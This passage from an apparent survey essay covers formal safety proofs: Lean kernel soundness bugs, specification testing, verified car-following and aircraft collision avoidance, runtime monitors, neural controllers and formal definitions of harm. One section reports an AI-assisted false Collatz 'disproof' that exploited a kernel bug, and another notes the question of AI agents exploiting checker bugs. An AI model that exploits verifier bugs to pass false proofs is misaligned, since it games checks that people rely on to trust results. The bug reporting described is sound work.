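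For every computer program, though, there is an equation of this kind that has a solution for a given *n* exactly when the program stops on input *n*. So *N* exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. No algorithm can decide this for every program, even with an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any given program stops on a given input. More elaborate definitions lead to even harder questions, with no upper limit on the difficulty.

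Meta's textbooks are a better reason for caution than the theorem, which assumes a translator that must handle every text of this kind, always give an answer and never make a mistake. Human experts have no general method that meets this standard either. A practical translator can write "if *N* exists, then …", or ask the author to prove that it does. Mathlib's function for finding the least number with a given property, for example, requires a proof that such a number exists. The theorem also deals only with whether a term refers to anything, which is a small part of what people mean by the term.

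### Errors in the checker itself

The kernel is a program too, and in 2026 people found several bugs in it. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI help. (The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, always leads to 1.) It relied on a bug in which the kernel dropped some parameters of certain nested definitions without checking them, so a nonsensical parameter could be used to prove anything. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short example and reported it on 28 July. The Lean team pushed a fix an hour later, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026).

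The false proof had also passed an older copy of nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language. That copy had an unrelated bug, which nanoda's developers had fixed a week before. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, remarked that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. de Moura, who created Lean, concluded instead that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed a different bug in each program. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI system specialized in security to look for more mistakes in the Lean kernel, and nanoda caught every one it found, which supports de Moura's view.

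Since October, Lean has come with four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which has been proved never to accept a contradiction, provided the set theory behind the proof is consistent. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. In November, mathematicians used con-leche to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

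Kernel errors therefore seem manageable. Repairing the kernel protects every theorem at once, and AI systems are good at finding what needs repair. Unfaithful definitions have no such general repair, because each one misdescribes its own subject.

### Physics in proof assistants

People have formalized parts of physics with more modest aims than a proof about Yang–Mills theory. Hajnal Andréka, István Németi and colleagues in Budapest wrote a short list of axioms for special relativity in first-order logic. The main axioms are that every observer in steady motion measures the same speed of light in all directions, that all such observers see the same events, and that each is at rest in its own coordinates. Mike Stannett and Németi then used the proof assistant Isabelle to check that no such observer can move faster than light relative to another. A 2023 version extends the result to general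 relativity, for observers who meet at a point.

The theorem is about observers, so it doesn't imply that nothing travels faster than light. Gergely Székely, a member of the group, showed that the axioms of special relativity are compatible with faster-than-light particles.

In chemistry, Tyler Josephson's group formalized two theories of how gases stick to surfaces, along with some gas laws and equations of motion. One of the theories, by Brunauer, Emmett and Teller, is a standard way to measure the surface area of powders. It gives the amount of gas on a surface, counted in full layers, as

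*Cx* / ((1 − *x*)(1 − *x* + *Cx*)),

where *x* is the pressure divided by the pressure at which the gas condenses, and *C* is a constant. The derivation adds up infinitely many possible layers, each less common than the one below by the factor *x*, and this sum is finite only if *x* is less than 1. With *C* = 100 and *x* = 2, the formula gives about −1, a negative amount of gas. While writing the proofs, the group found that Lean demanded mathematical conditions that the original derivations had not reported. At *x* = 1, moreover, Lean's rule for division by zero makes the formula give no gas at all, although the predicted amount grows without limit as *x* approaches 1.

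The largest collection is PhysLean, now called Physlib. Joseph Tooby-Smith started it in 2024 as a library for particle physics, and it now accepts results from any area of physics, including quantum information. Every definition must come with an explanation in terms of physics, so that a physicist who reads little Lean can compare the two. A separate section with lighter review is open to large contributions from people or AI systems.

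Tooby-Smith also tried to formalize a widely cited 2006 paper on models with two Higgs fields instead of one. The paper gives conditions under which the energy of the fields can't fall without limit. The attempt exposed an error that invalidates the paper's main theorem. Formalizing the generalized Stein's lemma, a quantum theorem, revealed only minor imprecisions in the proof being formalized, although an earlier proof had a serious gap.

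Most of the errors were missing conditions or faulty steps, which proof assistants are good at finding. None of this work can show that a real powder behaves as the theory of layers assumes. The libraries also cover fundamental theory much better than the friction, wear and contact that a model of the robot arm would need.

### Testing a specification

Several tests can catch a formal statement that doesn't say what was meant before anyone relies on it. A second person can write the statement independently for comparison. Someone can also try to prove consequences that should follow from the statement, and absurd ones that shouldn't. The requirement that the robot arm never press on anything with more than 50 newtons of force is simple enough to try these tests on.

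An engineer might require that the peak force, defined as the least upper bound of all the forces during a run, be at most 50 newtons. Mathematicians would define it that way on paper, but in Mathlib the least upper bound of a set of real numbers with no upper bound is 0, so a run in which the force grows without limit has a peak force of 0 and counts as safe. If forces to the right are positive and forces to the left are negative, a steady push of 400 newtons to the left also passes, because −400 is less than 50.

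The engineer finds the second mistake by trying to prove something absurd. They ask an AI prover to show that a run with a steady force of −400 newtons is safe, and the prover succeeds.

The first error shows up when we try to prove that if a whole run is safe, every part of it is safe too, as should be the case. Suppose the force at time *t* seconds is 1/(1 − *t*) newtons, from 0 up to but not including one second. The formal statement counts the whole run as safe because the force has no upper bound, but it doesn't count the first 0.99 seconds as safe, because the force reaches 100 newtons. The proof fails because this run is a counterexample.

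Independent restatement catches both. A second engineer, who has seen only the English sentence, writes that the size of the force is at most 50 newtons at every moment. The prover can show that this version implies the first, but it can't show the reverse, because both bad runs satisfy the first and violate the second. This works best if the two authors are likely to make different mistakes, which is less certain if both are copies of the same AI model.

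The premises need testing too, because anything can be proved from a contradiction. Suppose one file assumes that everything within the arm's reach has a stiffness of at most 20,000 newtons per metre, and another lists a steel bracket within reach at 80,000. Lean will then accept a proof that the force never exceeds 50 newtons, or that it never exceeds 1. So the engineer should try to prove the 1-newton limit and suspect the premises if the proof succeeds. A better safeguard is to construct a case that satisfies all the premises, as Hilbert did for geometry. For example, an arm moving at 0.1 metres per second towards a pad with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre would satisfy them, and would press with a force of about 14 newtons.

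AI provers can run hundreds of such tests with little compute, but someone still has to think of them, and knowing robots helps more with that than knowing logic. A push through the point of a needle still passes every test above, because both engineers translated the same English sentence about force. Only someone who knows how skin gets injured would catch this mistake.

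## Safety proofs for cars and aircraft and the assumptions they rest on

The strongest existing safety proofs about physical machines concern cars that keep their distance and aircraft that avoid each other. Each proves an inequality between quantities such as distance, speed or force from a few assumptions that someone can check by measurement or enforce.

### Hybrid systems and invariants

The position and speed of a computer-controlled car change continuously, while its controller makes decisions at separate moments, perhaps ten times a second. A model that combines continuous change with separate decisions is called a hybrid system. The computer scientist André Platzer developed differential dynamic logic to prove theorems about such systems, and the proof assistant KeYmaera X checks proofs in this logic.

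Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, used this logic for a car that follows another in a single lane. The state of the model consists mainly of the positions, speeds and accelerations of both cars and the time since the last decision. In each round, the car in front may choose any acceleration within its physical limits. The car behind may do the same if its choice passes a test, and otherwise it has to brake. Both cars then move according to

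*x*′ = *v*, *v*′ = *a*

for at most a fixed response time, and the next round begins. The theorem has the form

start → [(control; motion)*] safe.

The square brackets mean "after every possible run", and the star allows any number of rounds. The theorem therefore covers trips of any length and anything the driver in front might do within the limits.

Nobody can check infinitely many runs one at a time, so the proof uses an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that no round can make false. Suppose the rear car can always brake at 4 metres per second squared or more, and the front car never brakes harder than 8. Braking from speed *v* at a rate *b* takes a distance of *v*²/2*b*. If both cars now braked to a standstill at these rates, the final gap between them would be

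*G* = gap + *v*_f²/16 − *v*_r²/8,

where *v*_f is the speed of the front car and *v*_r that of the rear car. The invariant is that both the gap and *G* are positive.

While the rear car brakes, the gap changes at the rate *v*_f − *v*_r. The second term falls at a rate of at most *v*_f, because the front car brakes at no more than 8. The last term rises at a rate of at least *v*_r, because the rear car brakes at 4 or more. These rates sum to at least zero, so *G* never falls. The cars can't touch while *G* is positive, because at the moment of contact the gap would be zero and the rear car at least as fast as the front one, which would make *G* zero or negative.

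If the rear car instead accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, *G* can fall at up to 1.75 times *v*_r. A car that starts at 20 metres per second covers 10.4 metres in half a second, so *G* falls by at most 1.75 times that distance, or 18.2 metres. A controller with a response time of half a second may therefore allow this acceleration only if *G* is above 18.2 metres. Otherwise it must use a lower acceleration or brake.

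KeYmaera X can check arguments about rates of change without solving the equations of motion, which helps when they have no closed-form solution. Prebet and colleagues proved the theorem with symbols in place of these numbers and let the response time and braking power vary within bounds. KeYmaera X checked the main proof in about 15 seconds.

### The right distance to the car in front

The same reasoning gives a following distance. It is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. The smallest safe distance is

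*d* = *v*_r ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*_r + *a*ρ)²/2*b* − *v*_f²/2*B*,

or zero if this is negative. Here ρ is the response time of the rear car, *a* its greatest acceleration during that time, *b* the braking it can count on, and *B* the hardest braking of the car in front. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the front car.

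If both cars are driving at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), with the same limits as before, the distance is

10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres.

Suppose that ice reduces the rear car's braking to 1.5 metres per second squared. Its braking distance grows to 154 metres and the safe distance to about 139. If the rear car still follows at 43 metres and the car in front makes an emergency stop on a dry patch, the rear car hits it at 17 metres per second, or 61 kilometres per hour. As with the robot arm and the steel bracket, the theorem is still true but doesn't cover this case. Whether its guarantee applies depends on a constitutive relation, the friction between tyre and road.

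The front car's braking matters just as much. If the ice limits both cars to 1.5, the safe distance is only 31 metres, but the rear car can't count on this because it can't tell what tyres the front car has. It would be cautious to make *B* infinite, as if the front car could stop dead, but the safe distance on a dry road would then be 68 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because traffic could no longer flow normally. They want regulators to set the parameters, with different values for wet roads, ice and snow.

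"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues for a proof because testing takes too long. It puts the risk of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving, and suggests that society would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing this by test driving would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

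No rule can prevent every accident. A car in the middle of a busy motorway can do nothing if the cars around it drive into it, and it can avoid that risk only by staying parked. The rules are therefore meant to ensure that the car never causes an accident, which is a weaker property than never being in one. For example, the car must keep a safe distance, not cut in recklessly, and take care where visibility is limited. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalizes the model in KeYmaera X and proves it safe and optimal for motion along the lane.

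IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, covers the assumptions in such models. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), it defines a minimum set of assumptions about how drivers, cyclists and pedestrians can reasonably be expected to behave in common scenarios. The standard specifies which quantities of motion a safety model has to consider, such as the hardest braking of the car in front, but does not set their values. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024) describes ways to choose and validate values for a given situation. IEEE adds that following it "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system".

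### Collision avoidance in the air

An aircraft in flight can't brake to a standstill as a car can, so its safety proof has to rely on getting out of the way. In the 1970s the US Federal Aviation Administration began developing TCAS, an onboard system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. TCAS has prevented many collisions, but in 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany after it and air traffic control had given conflicting instructions. The successor system, ACAS X, takes its advice from a large precomputed table that scores each possible instruction in each situation.

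Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, worked out when such advice is safe. They counted an encounter as safe if the two aircraft are never within both 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. The table divides the possible situations into about 29 million regions, too many for a direct proof, so they ignored it at first and determined the positions and speeds from which a pilot can safely follow each instruction.

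For example, the system may instruct a pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. If the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of *g* or more, the lowest permitted path is a parabola until the aircraft reaches the required climb rate, then a straight line. Every other permitted path lies above it. The instruction is therefore safe if the other aircraft always stays beside or below the protected zone around an aircraft on this lowest path. A proof checked in KeYmaera X shows that the two aircraft cannot come dangerously close as long as the system gives only instructions that meet this condition.

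The proof assumes that the aircraft keep a constant horizontal velocity relative to each other and that the other aircraft keeps its vertical speed. It also assumes that the pilot obeys within a certain delay and with at least a certain acceleration.

Jeannin and colleagues then compared their safe regions with the table from version 13 of ACAS X, which was still in development. The table stores scores for 648 billion states, and checking them took about eight days on 480 processor cores. In about 15 billion of the 196 billion states with no earlier instruction, the table's choice failed the condition although another instruction would have met it. Many of these cases are harmless, because ACAS X is designed not to alarm pilots too early and often corrects its advice later. A second theorem therefore allows one later correction, which left between 32 million and 899 million bad choices, depending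 on the assumptions about the pilot.

One case from the first comparison can be checked by hand. An aircraft is climbing at 33 feet per second. Another, 4,000 feet away and 600 feet higher, is descending at 25 feet per second. They approach each other at 200 feet per second, so they pass after 20 seconds. If neither changed its vertical speed, the first would climb 660 feet and the second would descend 500, so they would pass 560 feet apart. But the table's instruction to the first pilot was not to climb. If the pilot levels off immediately, the first aircraft rises only about 70 feet more, and the second passes about 30 feet above it. A later instruction could still prevent the close pass. The ACAS X team had found the same behaviour in simulations and was already working on it.

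Some of the remaining cases may not be dangerous either, since the proved conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary. However, ACAS X interpolates between the stored states, and the comparison covered only the stored states. The comparison also assumed that the system knows both aircraft's exact positions and speeds. Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification.

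Later work has weakened the assumptions and reduced the effort. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) treats the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may also change course, and proves that the first pilot can always avoid a collision from certain starting positions. The proof still assumes a limit on how sharply the other aircraft can manoeuvre, because no strategy works against a strictly more manoeuvrable one. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the original proof took hundreds of hours of human work, and presents a method that derives the explicit safe region automatically.

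### From measurements to limits

The car's theorem uses the true gap and the true speeds, but the controller has only measurements of them. Suppose the sensors can be wrong by one metre about the gap and by 0.5 metres per second about each speed. In the worst case, the rear car is faster than measured, the front car is slower and the gap is smaller. The measured gap then has to be 48 metres instead of 43. With this larger gap the proof still holds, provided the maximum measurement error is known.

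Measurement error matters more in a chaotic system such as the weather, where it grows exponentially. The conventional limit for weather forecasts is about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports useful predictions of past weather up to at least 33 days ahead, after an optimization program had adjusted the starting data to improve them. So starting data that would give much longer forecasts exist, but the result doesn't provide a way to find them before the weather has happened.

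The car takes new measurements at least every half second, and the proof covers only the time until both cars could have stopped, about six seconds. This largely avoids a common objection to safety proofs, that nobody could gather enough data about the initial state of the world.

Limits are easier to establish than exact values. An engineer needs to know only that the brakes will deliver at least 4 metres per second squared, not that they will deliver 6.3 on a particular afternoon. But relying on limits makes the car cautious. In good conditions it keeps more distance than it needs, and if the limits are very loose it may hardly be able to drive at all.

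The limits come from tests. In conformance testing, engineers record how the real machine behaves and check whether the model allows that behaviour. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) shows how to build a model that passes by taking one that predicts a single outcome and adding a set of possible disturbances just large enough for the predictions to include every measurement. For an autonomous car, software can then compute all the positions the model allows and check that none overlaps with positions other traffic might reach.

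This guarantees agreement only with the tests that engineers have run. Suppose the weakest braking in 999 test stops was 4 metres per second squared. If the next stop takes place under the same conditions, it has a one in 1,000 chance of being weaker than all of these, because each of the 1,000 stops is equally likely to be the weakest. Such statistics can supply part of ε, the probability that the world model is wrong, but tests on dry asphalt don't give the probability of weaker braking on ice.

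### When the model has already failed

No model fits perfectly, so engineers can also check its assumptions while the machine is running. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method that derives a runtime monitor from the verified model and proves the monitor correct. The monitor is a program that compares each decision and each new measurement with what the model allows.

One example is a water tank whose controller adjusts the flow at least once every two seconds. Suppose the tank holds 10 litres and currently contains *x* litres. To prevent an overflow, the controller must set the net inflow to at most (10 − *x*)/2 litres per second. A monitor first checks whether the flow setting is within this limit. If it isn't, the monitor replaces it with a safe setting, and the proof still applies. The monitor also checks whether the water level has changed by as much as the flow setting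 implies. If it hasn't, the model is wrong, perhaps because rain is getting in.

The monitor's protection then depends on how wrong the model is. If rain adds at most 0.1 litres per second, no more than 0.2 litres can arrive before the next check, so a controller that always leaves room for another 0.2 litres will prevent an overflow. If a burst pipe adds 5 litres per second, up to 10 litres can arrive before the monitor detects anything, and an outlet that drains one litre per second can't keep up. Mitsch and Platzer therefore guarantee a safe fallback only if the real system's deviation from the model has a known limit. Without that limit, the monitor still detects deviations when it takes measurements, but the fallback can at best limit the damage.

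A car on ice can be in the second situation. A monitor that compares requested with actual braking will detect the ice when the car first brakes hard. If that happens in an emergency at 43 metres, the car is already 96 metres too close. Braking gently beforehand reveals little, because a car that can brake at 1 metre per second squared may not be able to brake at 4. The car needs some other warning, such as a thermometer or a report from the cars ahead, and the safety case then depends on that warning too.

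A monitor must also allow for sensor error, or it will keep raising false alarms. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors give only partial information about their state.

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, October 2026) applies this approach to Autoware, open-source software that drives real cars. It proves that a simplified vehicle heading for a point on its planned route stays within a narrow band around an arc to that point, and that it can reach the point at about the right speed. To check whether the theorem applies to the real controller code, Ishii ran 163 simulated drives through Tokyo's Shinjuku district and divided the recordings into thousands of short stretches.

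With tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 metres per second, the software met every condition in 84 per cent of the stretches in a simple simulator and 77 per cent in a more detailed one, and it reached its target in all of these. In the other stretches, the proof didn't apply, because either the starting conditions were wrong or the car broke a condition on the way. All the driving was simulated, and the monitor read the recordings afterwards, so it could not have intervened. The theorem covers following a planned route but not other traffic, so a car could follow its route precisely and still hit another vehicle.

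### Controllers that have learned to drive

A proof about the allowed choices applies even to a neural network, which has no readable rules, because testing a choice doesn't depend on how the controller reached it. Prebet and colleagues applied their car-following theorem to a network they had trained to choose between braking, holding its speed and accelerating in a widely used driving simulator. When the car in front braked hard, the network's car crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, although every run began in a state from which a crash was avoidable.

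They then added a monitor that overrides unsafe choices and, in a separate experiment, a shield that selects the safe choice the network rates highest. Neither version crashed in 1,000 runs. The network had learned badly because cars in the simulator rarely brake hard, so its training included few emergency stops.

A second, smaller network trained with frequent emergency braking had no crashes in 1,000 test runs. Prebet and colleagues then used a verifier to search all permitted states and found 11,059 regions where the network's choice could fail the test. Simulations started from those regions produced 8,713 crashes when the car in front braked hard.

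The verification also exposed faults in the simulator. In its default setting, the action called "brake" lowered a target speed by 5 metres per second, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would speed up to 15 when told to "brake". A few of the crashes happened even when the car braked fully from the start, which the theorem rules out. The simulator had calculated the motion in steps that were too coarse, and these crashes disappeared with finer steps.

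A network that passes the verifier's search no longer needs a monitor to keep it within the proved limits, and its safety guarantee holds indefinitely. The search only has to check one decision from any state that satisfies the invariant, because the hybrid-system proof extends the result to any number of decisions. Many other tools track the network and the machine together through time. *Vancomycert* (2026) explains that their approximation errors build up with each step, so they can establish safety only for a limited period. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) puts the usual limit at a few hundred steps. That paper combines a check of the network with a proof about the rest of the system in the proof assistant Rocq to obtain a guarantee for all future times.

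Network size remains the main obstacle, because verification time grows exponentially with it. The second driving network had only two layers of 16 neurons, and verifying it took almost two hours. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2026) avoids an exact search by training the controller together with a mathematical certificate of its behaviour, using bounds that are quicker to compute.

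Other researchers let a network learn the safety certificate itself, a function meant to separate safe states from unsafe ones. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) points out that such a certificate guarantees nothing until someone verifies it separately. For large systems, verification often means sampling many states, which establishes a high probability of safety over a limited period.

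The simulator gave the driving networks the cars' positions and speeds as numbers. On a real road, other software would have to obtain those numbers from cameras and radar, and the theorem assumes that this software has not missed the car in front.

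## Defining harm and other safety properties

Existing safety proofs for cars and aircraft set limits on distances, speeds and forces, which engineers know how to measure. People also want AI systems not to hurt or manipulate anyone, but a proof can cover such a property only if someone defines it formally. Before physicists relied on a term like entropy, they required that different people measuring it get the same result, that the result not depend on how they describe the situation, and that the definition sort cases correctly. Safety properties differ greatly in how well they meet these requirements.

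### Distance, force and temperature

The distance between a robot arm and a person meets the first two demands almost perfectly. Two engineers with different instruments will agree on it to within a known error, wherever in the room they measure it from. Speed takes slightly more care, because an arm on a moving trolley can be still relative to the trolley but moving fast relative to a bystander. Force and temperature are just as easy to measure.

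The difficulty is separating harmful cases from harmless ones, because people care about injuries rather than forces or temperatures themselves. Suppose a rule forbids surfaces hotter than 70 °C. When skin at 33 °C touches a thick piece of steel at 70 °C, the boundary between them reaches about 67 °C almost immediately, which can cause a burn within about a second. If the surface is wood at the same temperature, the boundary is only a little above 40 °C because wood gives up heat much more slowly, and a brief touch does no damage. Engineers can fix the rule by setting a separate limit for each material and duration of contact, which requires more measurements but no new concepts.

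### Keeping data on a device

In 1982 the computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined secrecy as a property called noninterference. Roughly, a device keeps information secret if everything an outsider can observe would be the same whatever that information was.

The definition is exact, but it is too strict. When a lock with a four-digit code rejects 1234, a thief learns that the code is not 1234, so every working lock violates noninterference. Engineers therefore permit certain leaks or limit their size. The lock leaks only about 0.00014 bits of information when it rejects 1234, because 9,999 of the 10,000 codes are still possible.

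The verdict also depends on which observations the model includes. Suppose the lock compares the digits one at a time and stops at the first wrong one. If the model includes only the messages on the display, the thief may need 10,000 attempts. If it also includes the time the lock takes to respond, the thief can work out each digit separately and needs at most 40. A proof of secrecy therefore holds only if outsiders can observe nothing beyond what the model includes.

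### Harmful DNA and listed DNA

DNA synthesizers make DNA strands to order, and some researchers have proposed building machines that provably cannot make dangerous ones. In the 2024 online discussion where Omohundro defended such proofs, a critic argued that this would require fully specifying harm. The critic wrote that precisely predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating the virus and a whole human body for years. The leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

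Another participant replied that the critic was attacking a far stronger property than the one proposed. The proposal's examples included synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens, which requires a list of those pathogens but no simulation. The critic had some grounds for the broader reading, since Dalrymple and colleagues had also written about keeping the risk of harmful applications below a bound. Omohundro agreed that nobody can yet tell automatically whether a sequence is harmful. In his version, the synthesizer makes a sequence only if a body that has judged it safe has digitally signed it, and the synthesizer erases its cryptographic keys if anyone tampers with the machine.

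The narrower property is much easier to define and prove. Every laboratory can compute whether a signature is valid and get the same answer, and the proof concerns software and tamper-resistant hardware, with no premises about human biology.

A list of forbidden DNA sequences offers no protection against a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed. A list of permitted sequences avoids this problem but blocks harmless research until a committee has reviewed it, and the committee can be wrong. Neither list covers laboratories that don't screen. With both lists, people still have to judge which sequences are harmful, and a proof that the system follows its list doesn't check that judgment. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, found that the documents for one list-based screening system did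 not state its security goals precisely.

A screen should also not present the absence of a match as evidence of safety. If a user has declared nothing that the screen can check, the software in *PEN-STACK* (2026) reports the design as "unassessed", and explicitly not as cleared.

### Harm compared with a default action

Most people who ask for safe AI mean something broader than a list. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticizes a Google DeepMind safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) for not formally defining "severe harm". The reviewers expected something like the patient outcomes used in medical safety cases or the injury scales used in the car industry. DeepMind deliberately left the threshold for severe harm open because it thinks society should set it.

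*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) proposes a mathematical definition of harm. It begins with a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. With either treatment 80 per cent survive, but doctors prefer Treatment 1 because Treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered without it.

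The definition uses a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its causes and of a noise term that represents everything the model leaves out. To find out what would have happened otherwise, one keeps the noise the same and changes the action. Let *U* be the person's utility, a number for how well off they are, and let *ā* be a default action. If someone takes action *a* in context *x* and the outcome is *y*, the harm is

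*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ *P*(*Y*_ā = *y*′ | *a*, *x*, *y*) · max{0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y*′) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)}.

The sum runs over the outcomes *y*′ that the default action might have produced. Each outcome adds to the sum only if it would have been better for the person, and in proportion to how much better.

With no treatment as the default and a utility of 1 for survival and 0 for death, Treatment 1 has an expected harm of zero. Treatment 2 kills 20 patients in 100, half of whom would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1. Expected benefit is defined like expected harm but with the two utilities swapped, and is 0.3 for Treatment 1 and 0.4 for Treatment 2. Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default, which is 0.3 for both treatments.

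An AI system that maximizes expected utility is therefore indifferent between the two treatments. Richens and colleagues suggest subtracting λ*h* from the utility, where λ sets how much extra weight harm gets. In a model of the drug aripiprazole, fitted to clinical trial data, they found a dose with 90 per cent less expected harm than the most effective dose and only 2 per cent less effect. They also prove that, under mild conditions, no objective that depends only on actions, contexts and outcomes is safe in every environment. For each such objective, the environment can change so that maximizing it does more harm than another action that is at least as good.

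### Harm as the cause of a bad outcome

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of utility instead of a default action. In their definition, an action harms a person if two conditions hold:

- The actual outcome gives the person less than the default utility *d*.
- There is an alternative action and a better outcome such that taking the actual action rather than the alternative caused the actual outcome rather than the better one.

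"Caused" here means that three conditions hold. First, the action and the outcome must both have occurred. Second, it must be possible to get the better outcome by switching to the alternative action while holding some other variables at their actual values. Third, if the action has several parts, no smaller set of those parts may meet the first two conditions. The harm is strict if switching to the alternative, with nothing held fixed, would have left the person at least as well off as they are.

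Holding variables fixed deals with a standard problem called pre-emption. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice had not. Bob would have lost the clubs either way, so Alice did him no harm if we simply compare what happened with what would have happened without her theft. Under the causal definition, we hold fixed the fact that Eve stole nothing. Bob then keeps his clubs if Alice doesn't steal them, so Alice harmed him. Richens and colleagues get the same result from a second version of their definition, which considers only the direct path from Alice's action to Bob's loss and ignores the path through Eve.

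### A case on which the definitions disagree

Richens and colleagues replied to the causal definition with the case of a drowning soldier. An officer on the river bank could swim out to rescue him, but two enemy sharpshooters are watching. The first will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier.

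If the default action is a rescue attempt, the officer did no harm under the counterfactual definition, because the first sharpshooter would have killed the soldier had the officer attempted a rescue. The causal definition gives the opposite result. The second sharpshooter clearly harmed the soldier, so the default utility must be higher than the utility of being dead. If the officer swims out while we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, the second doesn't fire either, and the soldier lives. Under this definition, the officer therefore strictly harmed the soldier, even though no rescue attempt could have succeeded.

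This verdict seems wrong, but the counterfactual definition avoids it only because the modeller chooses which causal paths to follow. If the modeller ignored the path through the first sharpshooter, the counterfactual definition would also count the officer as harmful. Beckers and colleagues object that the definition doesn't explain how to make this choice, so the modeller can tailor the result.

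Two further stories show why such a choice is unavoidable. In one, Alice steals one of Bob's two dollars, which prevents Eve from stealing both. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to save him, shoots him to spare him the pain. Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob in the first story, but Richens and colleagues report the intuition that she did not in the second. Yet the two stories have the same causal equations and differ only in their labels. Hilbert's axioms apply to anything with the right structure, which is why he could put chimney-sweeps in place of planes. If changing the labels changes whether an action is harmful, no definition that uses only the causal structure can be right, and someone has to supply a further input.

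For Beckers and colleagues, that input is the default utility. Failing to tip a waiter harms them in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects a tip, even if the equations and utilities are the same. Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage because it shows what people disagree about.

Suppose a self-driving car detects a stationary vehicle that it will hit in eight seconds. By the manufacturer's standard, the driver, Bob, needs ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the vehicle. If doing nothing is the default action, the counterfactual definition gives a benefit of 0.5 and no harm. But Bob says he would have swerved past the vehicle if the car had alerted him. If he is right and alerting him is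 the default, the harm is 0.5. Under the causal definition, if the model contains only the manufacturer's two options, doing nothing and steering into the fence, the car harmed Bob but not strictly. Adding an alert as a third option makes the harm strict.

The harm a car does can apparently depend on which options an engineer lists, unlike its speed. A specification can fix the options and the default in advance, which makes harm precise enough for a proof, but a court might still reject that choice.

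Sometimes the default is fairly obvious. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) deals with software that helps an expert by narrowing down the possible answers. The default is what the expert would have said alone, so harm occurs only when the expert would have been right unaided. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses silence as the default for a system that answers questions. Its guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the predicted odds of a harmful event by more than a set amount, though someone still has to specify the event.

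### What a clinical trial can measure

Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. A trial of either Treatment 1 or Treatment 2 would show that 50 per cent of patients survive without treatment and 80 per cent survive with it. These figures are consistent with the treatment harming any share of patients from 0 to 20 per cent. Survival figures alone therefore can't distinguish the two treatments, although the definition was meant to.

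Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, prefer interventionist harm, which counts a treatment as harmful if its average utility is lower than that of the standard treatment. Trials can measure this once someone has chosen the utilities, but Treatments 1 and 2 are again equal by this measure. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, argued that both approaches lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. The decisions can differ when harms get more weight than benefits, as "first, do no harm" seems to require.

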